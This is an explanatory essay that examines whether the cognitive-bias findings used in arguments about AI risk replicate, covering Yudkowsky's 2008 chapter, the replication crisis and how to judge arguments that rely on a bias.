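# How reliable are the cognitive bias findings used in AI safety arguments

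## Bias research and how it entered AI safety writing

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. Psychologists have studied these biases in experiments since about 1970, and people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence have used the findings since the mid-2000s. These writers mostly use them to explain why, if AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, so few people have tried to prevent it. Sceptics use the same research to explain why anyone worries about AI at all. Both arguments depend partly on experiments, and psychologists have since learned that many published experiments do not replicate.

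### Heuristics and the standards behind them

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and often good answer. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), the paper that set out the field, explained the idea with eyesight. People judge objects with sharp outlines to be near and blurred ones to be far. This usually works because distant things do look less sharp, but in poor visibility people consistently overestimate distances. Relying on sharpness is the heuristic, and the predictable error it causes in haze is the bias.

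The standard there is a tape measure, while for judgements of chance it is probability theory, as in the same paper's question about two hospitals. One has about 45 births a day and the other about 15. For a year, each records the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies born were boys. Which hospital records more such days? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The right answer is the smaller hospital, which needs at least 10 boys out of 15. The chance of that is about 15 per cent if boys and girls are equally likely. The larger hospital needs at least 28 out of 45, which has a chance of about 7 per cent. Over a year, that comes to roughly 55 days for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger.

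Biases are systematic errors, which matter more than scattered mistakes. When Kahneman shared the economics prize, the Nobel Prize committee (2002) said that small errors peculiar to each person would on average cancel out across a large population, while systematic ones would force economists to revise their theory. A claim of bias covers both what people answered and what they should have answered, and a critic can dispute either.

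### What Tversky and Kahneman claimed

The heuristics-and-biases programme, which uses people's errors to infer how they make judgments, grew out of a disagreement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, began working together in 1968–69, when Kahneman was teaching a graduate seminar on psychology and real-world problems, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings. Tversky told him about research that suggested people had a good intuitive grasp of statistics. Kahneman's own experience suggested otherwise, as he recalled in Harvard Magazine's *Rediscovering the Unconscious* (2014).

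Kahneman and Tversky's first joint article, from 1971, examined the casual statistical judgements of trained researchers in their own profession. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) recalled being struck that these researchers ignored sample size when they judged by intuition, although they knew the relevant principles thoroughly. The researchers trusted small samples too much and expected results from them to repeat far more often than they would.

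The 1974 paper describes three heuristics: judging probability by resemblance, judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind, and estimating a number by adjusting from a starting value. One of its experiments used a method that many later studies share. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group, or (0.7/0.3)², but the two groups gave practically the same answers.

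This is a between-subjects design, an experiment in which each person sees only one version of the question. The inconsistency appears only when the experimenter compares the two groups; no participant contradicted himself. Someone who saw both versions might well notice the difference and correct for it, so this kind of result is better evidence of how people first answer a question than of how they judge after careful comparison.

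Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, a more measured view than the popular summary of their work, in which people are simply irrational. They reported that some errors persisted when participants earned money for correct answers. They also found that experienced researchers made similar errors "when they think intuitively", though people with statistical training avoided the elementary mistakes. Kahneman also valued errors as clues to how the mind works, much as visual illusions are clues to how sight works. Even a contrived error can serve that purpose, but a bias can explain why whole societies neglect a danger only if its effect is large and occurs outside the laboratory. Psychologists led by Gerd Gigerenzer doubt that many of these responses are errors. Their view, called ecological rationality, is that one should judge a shortcut by how well it works in the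 environment where people use it.

### Yudkowsky's chapter of 2008

This research entered AI safety mainly through *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which also contains his chapter on AI. The bias chapter has little to do with AI in particular, and also covers engineered viruses, nanotechnology and physics disasters. It goes through the biases one by one, usually describing an experiment or two and then commenting on large risks.

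| Bias | What it means | What Yudkowsky drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may underrate the risk |
| Hindsight bias | Thinking, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was | People learn narrow lessons from disasters and stay unready for new surprises |
| Conjunction fallacy | Judging a detailed story more probable than a plainer one that includes it | Vivid scenarios, alarming or reassuring, attract too much belief |
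| Confirmation bias | Looking for support, and checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence | Risk assessors may search harder for mistakes in results they dislike |
| Anchoring and contamination | Letting irrelevant numbers or information pull an estimate | Films such as *Terminator* colour what people expect of AI |
| Affect heuristic | Judging risks and benefits by one overall good or bad feeling | A technology that promises much can seem safe for that reason alone |
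| Scope neglect | Caring hardly more when the number affected grows greatly | Ten times as many deaths do not call forth ten times the effort |
| Overconfidence, including the planning fallacy | Too much certainty, and forecasts of finishing too early | An expert's "million to one", without data behind it, deserves little trust |
| Bystander effect | Being less likely to act in an emergency when others are present | People wait to see whether anyone else is reacting |

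Yudkowsky expected some readers to suspect that the experiments were badly designed. He wrote that he lacked the space to address this, referred them to the original papers, and assured them that researchers had already tried the "obvious manipulations" and found the results robust. The rest of the chapter suggests which manipulations he meant. Experimenters had paid people for accuracy, in one case offering participants in China the equivalent of three months' salary. They had also told people about a bias and asked them to avoid it, tested engineers and doctors, and changed the conjunction fallacy task to rule out innocent misreadings.

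Those are real tests, and they partly answer the objection that participants were lazy or confused. But they don't show whether the published studies were a fair sample of all the studies psychologists had run, a question few people were asking in 2008. The assurance predates the book and appears in the same words in Yudkowsky's draft (2006). The chapter also contains at least one small error of the kind that second-hand accounts can introduce. Yudkowsky gives the low number in a well-known wheel-of-fortune experiment as 15, but Tversky and Kahneman reported 10. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason to check the original study when such details matter.

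Yudkowsky himself pointed out a larger gap. He wrote that there was "not yet experimental literature specific to the psychology of existential risks" (risks that threaten human extinction or something comparably final), and that there should be. The right-hand column of the table is therefore his extrapolation. The experiments dealt with students' theses, polluted ponds and smoke in a waiting room, and he often used "may" when applying their findings to extinction.

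He also worried about how readers might use the chapter. He argued that people who learn about biases but look for them only in opponents become slower to change their minds than people who have never heard of them. He advised readers to refute an opponent's factual errors first and, if there were none, to ask why the psychology matters. He criticised his own earlier forecast too. He had once put a 90 per cent chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, and by the time of the chapter he called that statement "complete gibberish".

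### From the chapter to a community

Far more people met these ideas online than in the book. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 his essays became the foundation of LessWrong, a discussion site for people who want to reason better. The collected essays, which readers call the Sequences, begin with heuristics and biases. Many people who later worked on AI safety read them early and began using "planning fallacy" and "scope insensitivity" (another name for scope neglect) as everyday terms. This readership overlapped heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Scope insensitivity was the bias that mattered most to effective altruists, because they ask donors to compare causes by how many individuals each could help, and people's feelings are a poor guide to that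 comparison.

Yudkowsky made the argument more bluntly in a 2009 talk, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to a report in The New Atlantis (2009), he went through much of the same list and ended by asking why the country spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. In the reporter's paraphrase, he concluded that we are crazy. The reporter objected that people find a detailed story more plausible because details supply reasons, and that plausible does not mean probable. He also argued that people disagree about which threats deserve money partly because they value different things. This second objection would hold even if the bias experiments were perfect, because liking football doesn't violate any rule of probability. Anyone who calls the spending a mistake has to argue about how large the threat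 is and what is worth giving up to reduce it.

### The replication crisis

In the early 2010s psychologists began to rerun published experiments in large numbers, and many of the reruns failed. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong's readers, discussed the best-known effort, the Reproducibility Project, in which more than 60 of 100 repeated experiments failed to replicate. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett replied in the *New York Times* that such failures are a normal part of science. She may be right about any single failure, but so many at once suggested that something was wrong with how results were published.

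Much of the trouble came from small samples. If a real effect shifts the average answer by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount, a study with 20 people in each of two groups will detect it only about one time in three. A complete record of such underpowered studies would therefore mostly show failures to detect the effect. If journals publish only the successes, the published studies all seem to agree. They also exaggerate the effect, because a small study detects it mainly when chance has inflated the difference.

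Kahneman himself relied on underpowered studies, which have too low a chance of detecting a real effect. His bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) has a chapter on priming, the idea that slight cues change behaviour, for example that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age. He warned priming researchers by e-mail of a "train wreck looming", as Scientific American's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* reported. Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) ran a statistical check on 31 studies from the chapter and estimated their typical chance of success at 57 per cent, which was probably too high. All 31 had succeeded, which would happen less than once in ten million tries if each had a 57 per cent chance. Kahneman replied in the comments that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", and noted the irony that his first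 paper with Tversky had been about this same mistake.

Priming is not one of the biases in Yudkowsky's chapter, though early LessWrong posts cited priming results, according to the site's own page on the replication crisis. The failure of priming studies to replicate doesn't show that the judgement biases are unreliable too, but it does weaken the argument that a finding is reliable because many laboratories reported it. Kahneman had trusted priming for that reason, and he later came to see unanimity among small studies as a warning sign. A 2006 statement that the results are robust rests on the research published by then, so each bias needs to be checked again with better methods.

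One such method is the direct replication, a new study that repeats the original method as closely as possible, usually with many more people. Another is the registered report, a study whose plan reviewers accept before anyone collects data, so the journal cannot reject the paper for a dull result. Both give fairer estimates of effect size, which is how large a difference is, not whether it is statistically detectable. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference of even a twentieth of a standard deviation will usually be statistically significant, but a difference that small is unlikely to explain why a society ignores a danger.

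### Questions to ask of a bias argument

A sceptic might argue that people fear AI because films have made disaster easy to picture. The first question is whether the sceptic has already shown the fear to be groundless and is using the bias to explain it, or is using the bias to show that it is groundless. The next questions are whether direct replications find the effect, how large it is, by what standard the judgement is an error, and whether specialists who have spent years on the subject make the same error as undergraduates. The last step is the removal test, which means restating the argument without the psychological finding to see what still follows. Very little follows in this case, because what remains is that some people who fear AI have seen films about it, and that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

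The opposite argument, that people underrate the risk of extinction because they cannot remember one, does somewhat better on the removal test. Even without the psychology, nobody can remember the extinction of their own species, so the lack of such a memory is poor evidence of safety. This does not establish how large the risk from AI is, and neither would a better-replicated experiment on memory.

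## Finding what a bias does in an argument

The easiest way to judge an argument that names a bias is to write it out in numbered steps, with the bias as one of them. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, set out to explain why warnings about AI have caused so little alarm. His answer was the affect heuristic. Numbered, the argument goes roughly like this:

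1. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.
2. Most people would turn down a cheap new kind of nuclear power if it carried a 10 per cent chance of killing all human life within 50 years.
3. People have not reacted to AI with anything like that caution.
4. People judge risks largely by feeling, and the thought of extinction by AI arouses little of it.
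5. So the weak reaction comes from how the risk feels.

The bias enters at step 4. Wiggins stopped at step 5 and wrote that he did not want to discuss whether such estimates were reasonable. If a reader added a sixth step, that the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks, its only support in the list would be Hubinger's own estimate, which appears before any of the psychology.

Numbering the steps also shows which need checking. Step 3 is less certain than it looks. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study that points the opposite way. If the YouGov figure is right, many people already believe in the danger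 and carry on as before, so a bias that explains disbelief would not explain their behaviour. A simple alternative to step 4 is that some people have heard the 10 per cent estimate and think it is mistaken.

### Four uses of a bias

Biases are most often used to explain away other people's lack of concern. Yudkowsky wrote that people sometimes asked him why, if a threat to human survival was real, more people weren't doing something about it. The question implies that a real danger would have alarmed people, so their calm suggests the danger is probably not real. A bias is another possible reason for the calm, and Yudkowsky offered about ten. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, adds normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on as usual. Sceptics explain away concern the same way. In *AI and Rumors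 of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributed that concern to films about nuclear war, lost confidence in democratic government and the large audiences that scary stories attract.

A bias can also be a reason to correct a forecast. Suppose an engineer says, from experience alone, that the chance of an AI system escaping its developer's control is one in a million. Yudkowsky advised reading such figures as more like 20 to 1, though he said this was not an exact conversion. The correction raises the probability almost 50,000-fold, to about 5 per cent, so the size of the bias matters a great deal. In one experiment he cited, people said which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were right 90 per cent of the time. The same correction applies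 to someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone, because it moves estimates away from both 0 and 100 per cent.

Other arguments use a bias to predict what laboratories or the public will do. In his chapter, Yudkowsky describes flood plains where dams and levees stop the regular small floods, and people then take fewer precautions. The floods that get through cause so much damage that the average yearly damage rises. By analogy, one might predict that if AI companies quickly fix every minor fault, the public will be less prepared for a serious one.

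Finally, a bias can be a reason to choose one procedure for making estimates over another, without supporting any particular estimate. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking an expert on a dangerous explosive for a best guess, then for a range that is 98 per cent certain to contain the true value. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety used this method. People tend to start from their best guess and adjust too little, so the range is too narrow. Anyone surveying researchers about when AI will be able to do their jobs could therefore ask for the earliest and latest plausible dates before the best guess.

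### What each use needs

An argument from bias may need as many as five things to be true:

1. The effect exists, so that other researchers find it when they repeat the experiment.
2. It is an error by some standard that the person making the argument can state.
3. It is large enough to produce the result in question.
4. It reaches these people on this question, and not only students answering a questionnaire.
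5. It pushes in the stated direction.

Explaining away needs all five. A prediction doesn't need the second, because people on a flood plain who take fewer precautions will suffer the same damage whether or not they are being irrational. The size of the bias matters most when correcting a forecast, since the corrected number is only as accurate as the measurement of the bias. A change of procedure can be worthwhile even for a small effect if it takes little extra effort, such as asking for dates in a different order, which doesn't make a survey any longer.

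It is easy to assume that a bias pushes people in one direction when it could also push them in the other. Yudkowsky thought that films in which somebody saves the world might make people complacent, and PauseAI similarly says that fiction has taught audiences to expect a happy ending. The CSIS essay blames films for the opposite effect, a lasting fear of science out of control. PauseAI also uses attachment to the familiar to explain why people ignore the danger of AI, while *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it to explain why people fear AI as a threat to what they already have. Both explanations could be true of different people. Someone who relies on one of them has to show that it is the stronger influence on the people concerned, which takes more than a laboratory demonstration that the bias exists.

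Philosophers have closely examined the fourth condition, that the bias reaches these people. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, took an example from David Christensen, in which you attend a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the reverse, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. It seems reasonable to discount his opinion, but less so if he is also a professional contest judge trained to set favouritism aside. Ballantyne concluded that people should look for such counteracting influences before dismissing anyone, and he doubted that they usually do. AI researchers may have counteracting influences too. One who thinks the danger is slight has no memory of a human extinction, and one who thinks it is grave has probably seen *Terminator*, but the first may have spent years learning what the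 systems cannot do, and the second may have spent as long studying how they fail.

### The removal test

Once the steps are numbered, the removal test consists of crossing out the one that names the bias and reading what is left. Without step 4, Wiggins still has a useful comparison. Anyone who accepts the 10 per cent estimate but would refuse the power stations has to explain what makes AI different, and larger benefits might be an answer.

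Less remains of the PauseAI page without its account of bias. The page states that "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous" and otherwise mostly describes why people resist believing this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Describing this resistance may be reasonable in advice to campaigners on how to talk to people, but it gives a doubter no reason to change his mind.

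James Lewis, arguing the other side, did the same thing. He wrote that the question was not whether the people warning of extinction were right, "since they are not", and then asked why they said it. Without his explanation of their motives, his argument still has its list of false alarms, including a 1964 prediction that the world had entered an age of famine. The list is real evidence, and PauseAI concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. However, nobody would be left to record a correct one. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war once threatened human existence, so by his own account at least one such fear was sound.

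The test gives different results for the other uses. The engineer's "one in a million" would still have no data behind it, which is a reason to distrust it but not to replace it with 5 per cent. The prediction about AI companies could rest on flood records alone, without any psychological theory, but it would then depend on whether software faults resemble floods. The reason for asking about dates in a particular order would disappear altogether. It can still be sensible to rely entirely on a psychological finding when a mistake would do little harm, and the survey would be almost as useful if the effect turned out not to exist.

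### An illustration with invented numbers

Explaining away can change how probable a danger seems. A short calculation shows by how much, using illustrative figures rather than estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies carry a high risk of catastrophe and the other 80 carry a low one. Someone who knows only this should give any one of them a 20 per cent chance of being high-risk.

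Suppose the chance of seeing little alarm is 0.9 if the risk is low and 0.2 if it is high. Then 72 of the 80 low-risk technologies and 4 of the 20 high-risk ones cause little alarm. Only 4 of these 76 are high-risk, so seeing little alarm lowers the probability of high risk from 20 per cent to about 5. Public calm is evidence of safety in this case, so the people who asked Yudkowsky why nobody was acting raised a reasonable objection.

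Now suppose a bias keeps people calm about many of the dangerous technologies too, and raises the 0.2 to 0.7. Little alarm now greets 14 of the 20 high-risk technologies, along with the same 72 low-risk ones. The probability becomes 14 out of 86, or about 16 per cent. The bias has cancelled most of the evidence against the risk. If it were strong enough to raise the 0.7 to 0.9, people would be equally calm about both kinds of technology, and the probability would return to exactly 20 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

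new odds of high risk = old odds × (chance of little alarm if the risk is high ÷ chance of little alarm if it is low)

A bias that makes people overlook danger brings the fraction in brackets closer to 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The result could rise above 20 per cent only if people were calmer about dangerous technologies than about safe ones. Explaining away indifference can therefore cancel evidence against a risk without adding evidence for it. Anyone who wants a higher figure needs evidence about the technology itself. It is also unclear where a number like 0.7 would come from, since an experiment on students' answers doesn't measure how often whole societies stay calm about real dangers.

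The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. On the original figures, 16 of the 20 high-risk technologies and 8 of the 80 low-risk ones cause widespread alarm, so seeing alarm raises the probability that a technology is high-risk from 20 per cent to 16 out of 24, or 67 per cent. If frightening films and publicity-seeking companies can stir up alarm about 48 of the low-risk technologies, the figure falls to 16 out of 64, or 25 per cent. The sceptic then has a good reason to discount the alarm, but no reason yet to go below the original 20 per cent.

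### Accusing only the other side

Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning that every true idea which makes someone uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". If true ideas match these patterns as readily as false ones, finding a match doesn't help tell them apart. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) gives the example of moon colonies, which people might support because of decades of science fiction or oppose because they dislike anything new.

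People can give a psychological explanation for either fear or calm about AI. *Paranoia, cognitive biases and catastrophic thought patterns*, a forum post, links fear of catastrophe to negativity bias, the tendency to attend more to bad news than to good, while PauseAI attributes calm to denial. Survey data don't settle which is right. In the study that PsyPost reported, less neurotic and less lonely people tended to view AI more favourably. A sceptic could conclude from this that worry about AI is a symptom of anxiety, but a worried person could reply that anxious people notice dangers others miss.

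Ballantyne described how a person in such a dispute can be tempted to reason that he is right, that his opponent is intelligent and has seen the same evidence, and that only bias can explain her mistake. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone, including people who know far more. The writer C. S. Lewis called the habit Bulverism. His rule, quoted in Futility Closet (2023), was to show that a man is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong. If a man believes he has plenty of money in the bank, for example, the way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to add up his accounts.

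The rule also applies to stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) presents tales of AI manipulating people as more revealing about us than about language models. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. Either could be right about where the stories come from, but researchers can test whether a model manipulates people by studying the model. Yudkowsky made a similar point about asteroids. A critic may find a novel about an asteroid strike hysterical, but estimating how likely a strike is requires astronomy and the historical record.

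People seem to find it hard to judge bias even-handedly. They judge other people's bias by behaviour but their own by introspection, which does not reveal most biases. In a 2005 study that Ballantyne cited, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought self-interest influenced it more than students who supported it did. Psychologists call the general tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself the bias blind spot, though they dispute its causes. Ballantyne compared people to a pilot at high altitude, who cannot tell by introspection whether lack of oxygen has impaired her reasoning and needs an instrument. Knowledge may not help either. Yudkowsky cited experiments on gun control and affirmative action in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to favour their own side, apparently because they had more material for arguing against the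 other.

Some charges of bias are still worth making. Slate Star Codex allowed them when they reveal a surprising fact, such as that a drug's maker ran the trial, when someone has measured the bias, or when a less biased source is available. By that standard, the charges that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* are mixed. He wrote that some companies had used fear of AI to attract investors or to push for regulation of their competitors, which readers can at least partly check. He also wrote that people who have made alarming statements feel obliged to stay consistent with them, but this is just as true of people who have made reassuring ones. Ng added that any one person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

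People are better placed to accuse themselves of bias than to accuse others. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in an interview quoted by PauseAI that he had not wanted to think too much about the dangers, because it is hard to accept that decades of one's own work might do harm. No accuser could have known this about his thinking. His admission helps explain why he took so long to consider the arguments, but it does not show whether they are correct.

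Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of extinction forecasts, responded to the substance of the warning in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus (2026) rejected the forecast but also rejected others' attacks on Coxon's character. He separated what was true in Coxon's account from what was speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people inside the AI companies believed.

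## Reading the replication record

An argument based on a cognitive bias works only if the bias exists and is large enough to support the conclusion. Psychologists check both by repeating the experiment, preferably with more people. A single replication can be misleading, and many findings have never been retested, so it helps to know how often similar findings have replicated.

### The large projects

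The Reproducibility Project of 2015 repeated 100 published psychology studies, which gives a replication rate for the field but little evidence about any one study. In Many Labs 1 (2014) and Many Labs 2 (2018), Klein and colleagues instead had dozens of laboratories test a short list of effects, to see whether the results depended on who took part.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports its replication results. The teams drew papers at random from 54 journals in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, then tried to replicate those for which they could find resources and willing experts, and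 finished 164.

Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, runs a replication programme for research on judgement. His students repeat classic experiments, and the team has completed more than 120 direct replications. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 of them. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues gathered the close replications they could find of social priming, the kind of priming in Kahneman's book, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2024). The figures below for the 2015 project and Many Labs 1 come from a retrospective by Evidensity.

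| Project | Findings repeated | How many held |
|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 (2014) | 13 effects, in 36 samples | 10 of 13 |
| Reproducibility Project (2015) | 100 psychology studies | 36% |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 28 effects, in 125 samples | 15 of 28 |
| SCORE (2026) | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% |
| Hong Kong programme (2026 report) | 28 classics of social psychology and judgement | 16 of 28 |
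| Social priming (2024 review) | 49 findings, in 70 attempts | 17% of attempts |

"Held" here generally means that the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The SCORE researchers tried 13 definitions of success, and the share of successful replications ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. The highest figure comes from pooling each replication's data with the original's, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from counting a replication as successful if the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error.

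The size of the effects fell more sharply than the success rate suggests. In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 6 per cent of the variation to 1 per cent. Some shrinkage was bound to occur because the teams repeated only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance. But the smaller number is still the better starting point for using a bias to explain the behaviour of a whole society.

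A success rate of about half doesn't mean that half the findings are false. Replication Index points out that the rate could also come from many real effects that are smaller than reported, so that replications often miss them, or from a mixture of solid effects and non-existent ones. The rate is a starting point for judging a finding that nobody has repeated, but the original paper's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, is often a better clue. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier projects in which findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated 74 per cent of the time. Those that only just qualified as significant, between 0.005 and 0.05, replicated 28 per cent of the time.

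### Judgement findings and social priming

Classic judgement findings have replicated more often than social priming findings, though the figure of 16 out of 28 is a rough guide. It mixes judgement research with social psychology, and Feldman chose the studies for their influence, not at random. The earlier *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) covers judgement and decision-making alone, and reports 23 successes, 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 likely failures. The success rate is 59 per cent, or 79 per cent if partial successes are counted and inconclusive results are left out. Either way, a named judgement bias is more likely than not to exist, but the chance that it fails to replicate is too high to ignore. Researchers tend to underestimate that chance. Those who bet on the 28 replications put the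 average probability of success at 70 per cent, but 57 per cent succeeded.

Kahneman's confidence in social priming shows how wrong an expert can be about a whole literature. In his 2011 book, he told readers that "disbelief is not an option". Replication Index compared that passage with the weak statistics of the studies he cited. One of those studies, on old age and walking speed, had 30 participants. Mac Giolla and colleagues found 70 replications of social priming studies, 52 of them by teams with no connection to the original study. None of the 52 succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002 of a standard deviation, which is effectively zero.

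The other 18 replications had at least one of the original researchers on the team, and 12 succeeded. Defenders of priming can argue that the original researchers know how to create the delicate conditions the effect needs. But those researchers may also have had more reason to want a success. Mac Giolla and colleagues agree with the psychologist Daniel Simons that an effect adds little to knowledge if only one team can produce it and that team cannot specify the conditions it needs.

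In *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, Sherman and Rivers object that replicators picked particular studies instead of sampling the field. They also defend experiments in which each person sees several different cues. They have a point, because Mac Giolla and colleagues left such designs out, mostly because they lacked the necessary statistics. The near-zero average therefore applies to experiments that compare separate groups, as Kahneman's most striking examples did. Kahneman (2017) conceded that the effects could not be as large as he had written, but added that he had "not unbelieved" the studies and would be happy to see each one repeated with a large sample.

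### Why published effects are too large

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. The SCORE researchers examined every outcome in 200 papers and judged 2,747 of 3,066 claims, or 90 per cent, to be statistically significant. Psychologists correctly predict the results of their experiments less than 90 per cent of the time, so many failed predictions must have gone unpublished or been left out of the papers.

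Publishing only significant results inflates the reported size of an effect, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 20 people in each of two groups. With so few people, a difference is significant only if it reaches about 0.64. Roughly one team in eleven will find a difference that large in the right direction. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 0.8, four times the true one. If the true effect were zero, fewer teams would reach 0.64, but the average published effect would still be above 0.7, so a reader who saw only the journals could hardly tell a small effect from none.

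A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, does not solve this. Combining studies cancels random errors, but here every published study errs in the same direction, so the combined estimate would also be about 0.8, with a deceptively narrow margin of error. Statisticians can try to correct the estimate, but how well the corrections work depends on how much selection took place, which nobody knows. A large 2023 meta-analysis of priming studies used such corrections and concluded that the effect was real and robust, while independent teams who reran the experiments kept finding no effect. When the evidence conflicts like this, a few large replications with plans fixed in advance deserve more trust than a hundred small studies without such plans.

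Findings that failed to replicate are still cited partly because readers never hear of the failure. FORRT, a network of researchers who promote open science, explains that replications often appear as preprints, in a different journal from the original, or in a paper that covers a hundred studies at once. The original paper may carry no notice of them. Vivid results are also more tempting to cite than dull ones. Kahneman concluded that anyone who reviews a field should be wary of memorable findings from underpowered studies. Writers on AI risk face the same temptation because they usually want a striking example to open with.

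### Looking up a finding

FORRT runs a free database of replications. Its lookup page, *Has this study been replicated?*, covers more than 4,400 original findings, which readers can search by title, author or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). Each record lists the known replications, labels each one as successful, failed or mixed, and quotes the passage the label is based on.

It helps to confirm which paper reported a finding before searching for replications. In both his 2008 chapter and a blog post, *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky credited an experiment about a war in Nepal to a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. A reader who opened that paper commented that he could find no mention of the war. The experiment comes from a different 1975 paper, by Fischhoff alone, and anyone who searched under the wrong title would miss the relevant replications.

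The labels follow how the replicators describe their own results, as FORRT explains, so two teams with similar numbers can get different labels. Software also does some of the coding. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* describes an automated system that the developers built to find and code replications, and a game in which volunteers score points for spotting its errors. The replication paper is therefore the most useful source, followed by the quoted passage and then the label.

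"Mixed" is the label most likely to mislead. FORRT's *Mixed replication outcomes* applies it both when several attempts disagree and when a single attempt gave an unclear answer. For example, FORRT's *The effort heuristic* describes a single attempt to replicate a paper which claimed that people rate a piece of work more highly when they think it took more effort. The replicators repeated two of the paper's experiments. They confirmed one, failed to confirm the other, and got a mixed result when they tried that one again. A team might also call a result mixed if they found that an effect is real but the proposed explanation for it is wrong. That finding would undermine an argument that relies on the explanation, but not one that relies only on the effect.

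FORRT's page *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* warns that an empty record means only that nobody has entered a replication yet. The totals don't give a replication rate either. FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* lists 979 successes, 770 failures and 586 mixed results, but the page of mixed results counts 888, and its entries include a study outside psychology, on the preen oil of pied flycatchers. For effect sizes, the reader needs FReD, FORRT's other database, which shows original and replicated effect sizes side by side and lets the user change the definition of success.

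### Hindsight bias as a worked example

Fischhoff studied hindsight bias, the sense of having known it all along, in his doctoral experiments at the Hebrew University. He used a passage about the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read it without learning how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending presented as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then used the facts in the passage to estimate the probability of each of the four outcomes.

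Fischhoff (1974) reported in *Hindsight* that telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Someone who would otherwise have put a Gurkha victory at 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2) would put it at 50 per cent (even odds) after being told it had happened. The British actually won, so three of the four outcomes people were told were false. The effect appeared for these too, which rules out the possibility that people were simply remembering the history.

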